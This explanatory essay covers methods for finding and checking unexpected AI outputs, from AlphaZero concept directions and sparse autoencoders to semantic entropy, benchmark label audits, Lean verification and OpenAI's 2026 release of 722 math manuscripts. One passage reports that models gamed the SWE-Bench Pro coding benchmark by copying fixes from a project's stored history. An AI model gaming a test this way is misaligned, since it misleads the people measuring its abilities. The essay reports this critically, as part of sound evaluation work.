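Sometimes people can learn a pattern from examples before anyone has a word for it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Chess writers who read through its games had already noticed some of its habits, such as pushing pawns at the edges of the board. But people who study games this way are likely to notice ideas they already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the program's activations instead.

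They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in these activations, which they write as a list of numbers $v$. In any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several lines that it rates as worse. The method looks for a direction that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along a worse one. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. If $v$ is (0, 2, 0), $z_t^{+}$ is (1, 3, 0) and $z_t^{-}$ is (1, 1, 4), the totals are 6 and 2, so the condition holds. Among the directions that qualify, the method favours those with few non-zero numbers, to keep out irrelevant information. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

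The researchers tested the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. The condition held on 99% of new test cases for the presence of particular pieces, and on 92% for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles.

Most of the directions found in this way are familiar ideas, or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down as follows:

- **Difficulty.** They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which means the stronger one would be expected to score 68% against the weaker.
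- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. A concept passed if directions common in AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more accurately than directions common in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

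The last two filters would leave 17 or 18 of 1,000 candidates. The novelty filter compares a concept with a sample of games, so it could still pass an idea that strong players know but rarely get to use.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then took part in a test. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

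| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero put a bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. AlphaZero's detour, which the grandmaster called "clever", made the opponent advance the pawn and weaken the area around the king. In one later variation, this weakness made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen. The same grandmaster solved none of four puzzles about this concept at first, and two of four later.

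Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The increase is encouraging but doesn't establish that they learned the specific concepts. They may have picked up AlphaZero's general style, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had used that control when they taught the earlier network. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

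The concepts don't have names. Schut and colleagues could relate the one in the bishop puzzle to familiar ideas, such as gaining space, but they gave the players a set of examples instead. Using examples avoids the risk of a misleading label, but it makes it hard to check whether two players have learned the same thing.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks another model's activations into parts that people may be able to name. It is useful because single activations seldom have a clear meaning. As *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) explains, the usual hypothesis is that models represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. The autoencoder approximates the list of activations $x$ as

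$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $x_0$ is a fixed starting point, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. The number of features, $M$, is much larger than the number of activations, but for any one input nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

Training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and, in a common version, the total activity of the features. Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 4, and $x_0$ is zero. The autoencoder could reproduce these values from two features, one for each activation, with a total activity of 7. If it also has a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), it can reproduce both values from that feature alone, with an activity of 5. The penalty favours the single feature, which may correspond to a concept that affects both activations.

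HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, uses these features to propose explanations for an outcome. Suppose a newspaper wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) gives the steps, which would here be:

1. Convert each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and use a sparse autoencoder to turn the embedding into feature activities.
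2. Select the features that best predict clicks. One option is LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to zero.
3. Give a language model headlines that activate a selected feature strongly, along with others that don't activate it at all, and ask it to describe the difference.

The second step can also control for other variables. If sports headlines get more clicks and contain more exclamation marks, the newspaper can include each headline's subject in the regression, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of the subject for an effect of exclamation marks.

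*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are well suited to producing a list of concepts that nobody had specified. Many other methods are available when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, but they are less suited to this task.

A long list also makes chance findings likely. Among 10,000 features with no connection to clicks, about 500 would pass a test at the 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore formally tests all the hypotheses it generates. Its autoencoder was trained on separate text, so the features weren't fitted to the documents in the study.

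The features aren't fully stable. According to *FaithfulSAE* (2025), autoencoders that start from different random numbers or use different settings often learn different sets of features. A feature that appears in only one run might be a product of that run. The third step is the most delicate because a language model can write a fluent description of almost any group of headlines.

### Searching for surprises

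AutoDiscovery, the system that searches datasets for results that contradict GPT-4o's earlier answers, writes each hypothesis as a sentence, so there is no hidden pattern to translate.

If the model answers "true" $a$ times out of $n$ before a test and $b$ times out of $n$ after it, Agarwal and colleagues estimate its average belief as

$$\frac{1+a}{2+n} \quad\text{before, and}\quad \frac{1+a+b}{2+2n} \quad\text{after.}$$

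Suppose there are ten answers before the test and ten after it. If eight of the first ten are "true", the average is 75%. If only one of the later answers is "true", the average falls to 45%, which counts as a surprise. If four are "true", it falls only to 59%, which doesn't. The second average includes the earlier answers, so a hypothesis that gets ten "true" answers before the test counts as a surprise only if it gets none afterwards.

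The system tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. It used a tree search, as AlphaGo did, and returned more often to lines of inquiry that had already produced surprises. This search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies and came first on 17 of the datasets.

Three people rated each result from four of the datasets. They found 67% of the results surprising when shifts in the model's answers guided the search, compared with 21% and 15% when its opinion of what was useful or interesting guided it. Grouped by familiarity with the subject, raters found 62% to 66% surprising. The 67% is above that range, so it can't be a simple average of the groups' figures, and the evidence supports only "about two-thirds".

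The raters' judgements of interest and usefulness were less informative. The raters called 73% to 76% of results interesting and 78% to 80% useful, regardless of how the researchers had steered the search.

Surprise is a weak guide to whether a result is true. Many of the surprising results were hypotheses that the model predicted would hold but the data didn't support, and a small dataset can easily fail to show a real effect. A search through 500 hypotheses will also find some relationships that exist only by chance, and those are likely to be surprising. A reviewer would want to repeat the test on new data. The raters didn't judge whether a result had already been published, so the 67% doesn't measure how many results were new to the field.

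### Does the label describe what the model uses?

The other methods can produce a description that is easy to understand but wrong about the model. Suppose a feature is active in 200 of 10,000 headlines, and a language model labels it "asks a question" because 45 of the 50 headlines that activate it most are questions. Only 100 of the 1,000 questions in the collection activate the feature. The label therefore fits 90% of the strongest examples but only half of all the headlines that activate the feature. An editor who relied on the label to activate the feature would write questions, most of which would leave it inactive.

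A label can be tested by having people apply it to new examples without seeing the model's activity, then checking how well their labels match that activity. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this by having outsiders rate mug shots for grooming. If the first group had imagined the difference, the ratings would have been unrelated to the network's predictions. The relationship they found was weak, but the ratings were also noisy, since two people's ratings of the same face correlated at only 0.14. Averaging about 11 ratings per face, as the researchers did for the cases used for checking, gives a reliability of roughly 0.64 by the standard formula, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than the 2.5% in the table.

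Agreement on new examples still doesn't show that the model uses the feature. A network could respond to hair length, which goes with grooming, and pass the same test. A stronger test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Schut and colleagues did this inside AlphaZero by replacing the activations $z$ with

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

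where $v$ is the concept's direction, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the change, and the fraction adjusts $v$ to the scale of the activations. They used strategy puzzles grouped by theme, with 100 positions for each. Strengthening a theme's direction could make AlphaZero choose the right move more often in puzzles on that theme. The improvement was largest for directions that had also done best on new test cases. This is good evidence that the network uses those directions. However, the themes were ones that people had already named, so the experiment doesn't directly confirm the new concepts that the grandmasters studied.

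The equivalent test for the mug shots would alter only the grooming in a face and measure how the network's prediction changes. The experiment with volunteer judges altered faces in this way but measured the effect on people's decisions, so it didn't test whether the network relies on grooming.

A label can describe a model imperfectly and still be correct about the world. Heavy-facedness continued to predict judges' decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the network's prediction, so the people who named the feature had found something that the network captured only in part. That mismatch is a fault in the label for someone auditing the network, but it gives researchers studying judges a reason to investigate the feature further.

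## How should a reviewer test one unexpected output?

The chemist whose model ranked an unlikely compound first still has five possible explanations: random error, a shortcut, a flawed task, a result that is new only to her, and a real discovery. Making the compound and testing it would tell her whether it works, but that could take months. Several cheaper checks can rule out some of the explanations first. Roughly in order of cost, they are:

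| Check | What the chemist does | What the check can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the record and reproduce the output | Saves the input, model version and settings, then runs the model again | A chance result of sampling |
| 2. Resample and reword | Runs the model many times, with the compounds in another order or notation | A guess that changes from run to run |
| 3. Check the data and scoring code | Looks at how the laboratory recorded its compounds and what the score rewards | Shortcuts and task flaws that show up in the files |
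| 4. Search the literature | Looks for the compound under all its names | An old result, though never completely |
| 5. Change the suspected cause | Gives every weight to two decimal places and ranks the compounds again | The suspected shortcut or exploit |
| 6. Test on independent data | Ranks compounds with known effects from another laboratory | Coincidence, or a shortcut found only in the first laboratory |
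| 7. Obtain a proof or an experiment | Tests the compound on the bacterium and on human cells | A false claim, whatever its cause |

The best order depends on the output. If a model has written a program that a computer can test in seconds, the experiment should come first. A failed check doesn't always mean the output is wrong. If the compound drops down the list once all the weights have two decimal places, the ranking is no longer a reason to expect it to work, but the compound might still work.

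### Keeping the record

A useful record contains the exact input, the model's version and settings, the tools it used, its intermediate steps, and the number of attempts, including discarded ones. The number of attempts matters because the best of a thousand outputs can look impressive by chance.

A model's intermediate steps can explain how it succeeded when the final output doesn't. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that each call for a repair to a real open-source project, which automated tests then check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter, "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's recorded reasoning mentioned that the project had probably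 added this parameter around version 4.1. Without that record, a reader might have thought the model worked out the parameter itself rather than remembering it from release notes.

The next step is to run the model several more times with the same input and settings. If the output never recurs, it was probably a low-probability sample. This is strong evidence against a claim with no other support, such as a stranger's birthday, but not against a claim that a verifier can check, because one correct proof is enough even if the model never produces it again.

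### Agreement among repeated answers

Ten or twenty runs show whether a model keeps giving the same answer. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, because one answer can have many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement in meaning instead, as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
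2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the probabilities aren't available, count the answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

With $p_c$ as the share of group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out:

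| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Five, three and two | 1.03 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, meaning that a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. The same calculation on exact wordings gave 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared the model's new answers with the original claim.

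The grouping can go wrong. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. The method also needs about ten times as much computing as a single answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions later work that reduced the computing needed for such signals by using probes, small programs that read a model's activations.

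More seriously, the method won't catch mistakes that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on errors that a model had repeated in all 15 samples. The AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. It can fall below 0.5, the level of chance, because unanimous errors score zero, while correct answers sometimes vary a little and score higher.

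Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent ones. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Resampling can also lead a reviewer to reject a correct answer because it is rare. Suppose a model gives the right answer in one of ten runs. If the other nine runs all give the same wrong answer, the entropy is only 0.33, and a reviewer who trusts the majority will accept the mistake. If the other nine all differ, the entropy is 2.30, and a reviewer who relies on it will distrust every answer, including the right one. A reviewer who had relied on agreement among samples from AlphaGo's policy network would have rejected Move 37. When a verifier is available, reviewers should use agreement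 at most to decide which answers to check first.

Some versions of the method score a single claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes one that takes 25 other samples, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of the counts. The entropy is zero whether all 25 samples support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so a reviewer should look at the counts as well.

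Rewording the question can expose answers that depend on how it was phrased. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combined paraphrased questions with resampling and report that this detected hallucinations better on two standard question sets. But a mistake that a model learned from its training text would probably recur however the question was worded.

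Asking a different model can catch some of these mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. However, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

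The two figures are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas in Tan and colleagues' comparison the second model could also be right or give varying answers. A second model is a useful check, but its agreement is weaker evidence than that of an independent source. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

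### Data, scores and answer keys

To look for shortcuts, the chemist can sort her compounds by each recorded column, including those that shouldn't matter, and see whether any separates the active compounds from the inactive ones. To test the score, she can enter something that should do badly, such as bleach. If it ranks first, the score doesn't measure what she wants.

An output that disagrees with an answer key needs separate treatment, because the key may be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used models' predictions to flag suspicious labels in the answer keys of ten widely used datasets, then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the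 datasets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick drawings.

Only about half of the flagged labels were wrong, and a wrong label didn't mean that the model was right. The software flagged 5,440 labels in the image collection ImageNet, and workers rejected 2,916 of them. A majority preferred the model's suggestion for only 1,428 of those. For the other rejected labels, workers saw both objects, saw neither or couldn't agree.

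The more accurate the model, the more likely it is that a disagreement with the key comes from an error in the key. Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong and the model's errors are unrelated to the key's. If the model is right 80% of the time, the key rather than the model is wrong in about 17% of their disagreements. That share rises to about 50% if the model is right 95% of the time, and to about 84% if it is right 99% of the time. An unexpected answer is therefore a better reason to recheck the key when it comes from a more accurate model.

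Audits in 2026 found far more errors in difficult benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for the research organization Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After further human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350.

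OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February, although three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. It chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 problems are about 16% of the whole set, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest in the same way.

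OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Software agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some faults favoured the models, because weak tests accepted incomplete repairs.

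Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones did, so a model's answer can match the key when both are wrong. A reviewer who rechecks the key only where the model disagrees with it will miss these errors. It is better to have someone who has seen neither answer solve the problem again, along with a sample of the problems where the answers matched.

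### Looking for an earlier answer

A literature search can prove that a result is old but not that it is new, so the quality of the search matters. Language models are good at these searches. GPT-5, for example, found published solutions to ten Erdős problems.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a careful review of a Lean proof produced by the AI system Aristotle. A contributor known as KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that people credited AI with solving, searched for an earlier solution to this problem and found none. An earlier solution is therefore unlikely, though still possible. The problem's original wording was also vague, so people had to decide which question Erdős meant before they could say that the proof answered it.

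Lists of open problems also need to be checked against the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems, removed a group theory problem after a review of an earlier version because the literature already contained the answer.

### Changing the suspected cause

If a reviewer suspects a particular shortcut or exploit by this stage, they can remove it and run the model again to see how much of the result depended on it.

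In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, a project's stored history can contain the repair that the task asks for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from this history. When the coding company Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to a second-hand account from the software vendor Hyrax (2026).

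Before the change, Cursor had found that the model looked up the repair in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. The score then fell by only 14 points. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without looking anything up. A reviewer who finds that a model used an exploit therefore can't conclude that it would have failed without it.

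If the result holds up, the next step is to test it on independent data, which matters most for the predictive patterns in scans and heart traces discussed earlier. The reviewer should write down the exact claim before looking at the new data. Otherwise, small adjustments to the claim can make it fit the new cases too.

### What a formal proof settles

The strongest check of a mathematical claim is a proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the model or person that wrote the proof. However, *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) emphasizes that the kernel checks only proofs, so people must still compare the formal statement with the intended claim, as with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

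The kernel can accept a proof even when the formal theorem misstates the intended claim. For example, if a theorem begins "for every whole number that is less than 5 and greater than 10", anything that follows is provable because no such number exists. A realistic mistake, such as an extra assumption that makes the theorem much weaker than the paper's claim, would be harder to see.

*AIProver* (2026) gives a method for comparing the two versions. The reviewer goes through the ordinary statement clause by clause and finds the part of the formal statement that expresses each object, assumption, quantifier ("for every" or "there is") and conclusion. The reviewer then checks the formal statement for anything the original doesn't contain, a step people tend to skip. Another method, used in *Beyond the Library* (2026), is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language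 and compare the result with the original.

Models can help with this comparison but can't replace a person. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three incorrect formal statements that an AI system failed to catch in several rounds of checking. The system kept failing to complete the proofs and tried larger and larger rewrites. A person then constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the proof keeps failing.

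*FaithSieve* (2026) points out that when reviewers use Lean to check single steps of an ordinary proof, the formal version must match the original step. Otherwise, a successful check doesn't show whether the original step is correct.

If the formal statement correctly expresses the claim, a formal proof rules out nearly every way the claim could be false. It doesn't show that the result is new, important or easy to understand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which formally verified every solution that AI systems found to a set of 68 open problems, notes that the work of understanding those solutions has only begun.

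Outside mathematics, an experiment plays a similar role, but it is less conclusive because measurements can be wrong. The experiment also has to test the right claim. If the chemist's compound kills the bacterium in a dish, she still doesn't know whether it would make a safe drug.

### How much each pass adds

How much a passed check tells a reviewer depends on how many of the outputs being checked are false. For example, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia attempted Erdős problems listed as open. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of the 200 candidate solutions that reviewers graded, 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that the study addressed 13 problems, but eight of the solutions were already in the literature. That leaves five that seemed to be new, or 2.5% of the 200. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that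 Aletheia solved four problems on its own.

Suppose, then, that 2% of the outputs that reach a reviewer are real discoveries, and that a check passes 90% of real ones and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the numbers remaining after each check would be as follows:

| Independent checks passed | Real outputs left | False outputs left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 2% |
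| One | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Two | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Three | 14.6 | 1.0 | 94% |

Each pass multiplies the odds that an output is a real discovery by 9, twice the factor in the earlier example about predictive patterns. After one pass, the output is still probably false, even though the check sounds 90% reliable. Together, the three checks also reject 27% of real discoveries, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a single failure as final.

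A stricter check can replace several weaker ones. If 2% of outputs are real, and a check passes 90% of the real ones but only 0.1% of the false ones, then 95% of the outputs that pass are real. This is a good reason to run an experiment or seek a formal proof when the result matters.

The table, like that example, assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose that 5% of the false outputs contain an error that none of the checks can detect, and that each check still passes 10% of false outputs overall. Of the outputs that pass two checks, 24% are then real, rather than 62%. After a third pass, the share falls slightly, to 23%, because the third check rejects some real outputs but hardly any of the remaining false ones.

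Language models used as judges do share errors to this sort of degree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. They expressed the overlap as the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. One group of ten judges consisted of five small open models, each used with two prompts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent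 judges would.

Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. However, the majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate than that of the mixed group, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Using a different type of automated judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models repeated many of the language models' errors. For one important output, a reviewer will usually learn more from a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as running the code or measuring the compound's effect, than from asking another model.

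## How should review work when there are too many outputs to read?

The chemist can run all seven checks on one odd compound. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, far more than specialists could check that way in the following weeks. Reviewers of a release this large have to choose what to read first and what to leave unread, and they need a way to find out whether they chose badly.

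### The October release

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. It published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

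*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. The model's actual success rate could be lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong, or higher, because it may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out as minor.

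A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

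Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites Scientific American as saying that experts had detected the error. Both could be true, since OpenAI employs mathematicians. OpenAI's account is more specific, but the company is reporting on its own checking.

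The sources also differ on how much of the release a computer had verified. OpenAI's repository gives a Lean formalization for about 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results had gone out without full verification, which suggests that the other half were verified. The two figures may count different things, such as main results and all results. The 42% is the better figure because it comes from the repository, and Infobae still reported it on 29 November, along with the same three withdrawals.

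*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. This fits the expectation that errors of reasoning will mostly turn up in the part that hasn't been formalized. But a Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, and four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

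### The cost of reading

On average, each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. If a specialist needs 20 hours to check a manuscript, the remaining 719 would take one person 14,380 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

Mathematicians normally expect anyone who publishes a paper to understand its argument and to have checked it. If a company publishes proofs that nobody has understood, readers have to do that work.

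Even choosing what to read takes time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of summaries, which is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

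The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement that hundreds of mathematicians have signed, had warned that reviewers face growing pressure because models produce plausible but unreliable proofs that are hard to tell from correct ones. In The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, added that wrong drafts are easy to produce and that their errors spread when people build on them. The sign error had spread to two more manuscripts before anyone outside OpenAI saw them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

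The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It considers the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Its opposition was predictable, since its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. But the objection about reviewers' time doesn't depend on that pledge, and mathematicians who admire the results could share it.

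Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) notes that a few impressive results prove that AI systems can contribute to research, but don't show how often they succeed. Published failures would also help reviewers decide how far to trust a new proof. A model that offers proofs for only five of 500 problems in a field has at least declined to offer one for the other 495, while a model that offers proofs for all 500 probably can't detect its own failures.

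It would also help to know who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. If so, its record on those is weaker evidence of how it would do on questions from other people. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

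### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI had consulted outside mathematicians before the release. It wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it did so because the model's rate of progress had surprised the company's own mathematicians and led to discussions about how to inform the field. OpenAI was also under pressure because more than 8,000 mathematicians had signed a statement criticizing how it announced, in September, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

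OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer, another member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions.

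The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begin by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that do so anyway, AGMAI distinguishes two kinds of paper. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual route of preprint, journal and talks applies. For papers that nobody yet understands, it made the requests in the left-hand column:

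| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Search the literature, cite related ideas and write readable proofs | Uneven, by readers' accounts |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with earlier versions kept public |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | No name, an average computing cost, and reasoning summaries for ten results |
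| Formalize proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what is not formalized | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempted, without a list of failures |
| Fund the work of understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding how to spend the money | A promise to fund workshops and conferences |

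Leech and colleagues say that the same ten results also came with their prompts, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI didn't release the prompts it used. Either way, most of the results came without prompts. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is looking at community-run repositories and will improve the writing and citations in future releases.

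Engadget also mistakenly wrote that the advisory group, AGMAI, had "confirmed" the results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AGMAI stressed that its involvement did not validate them and that publication was only a first step. A company that names its advisers should therefore say what they checked, if anything.

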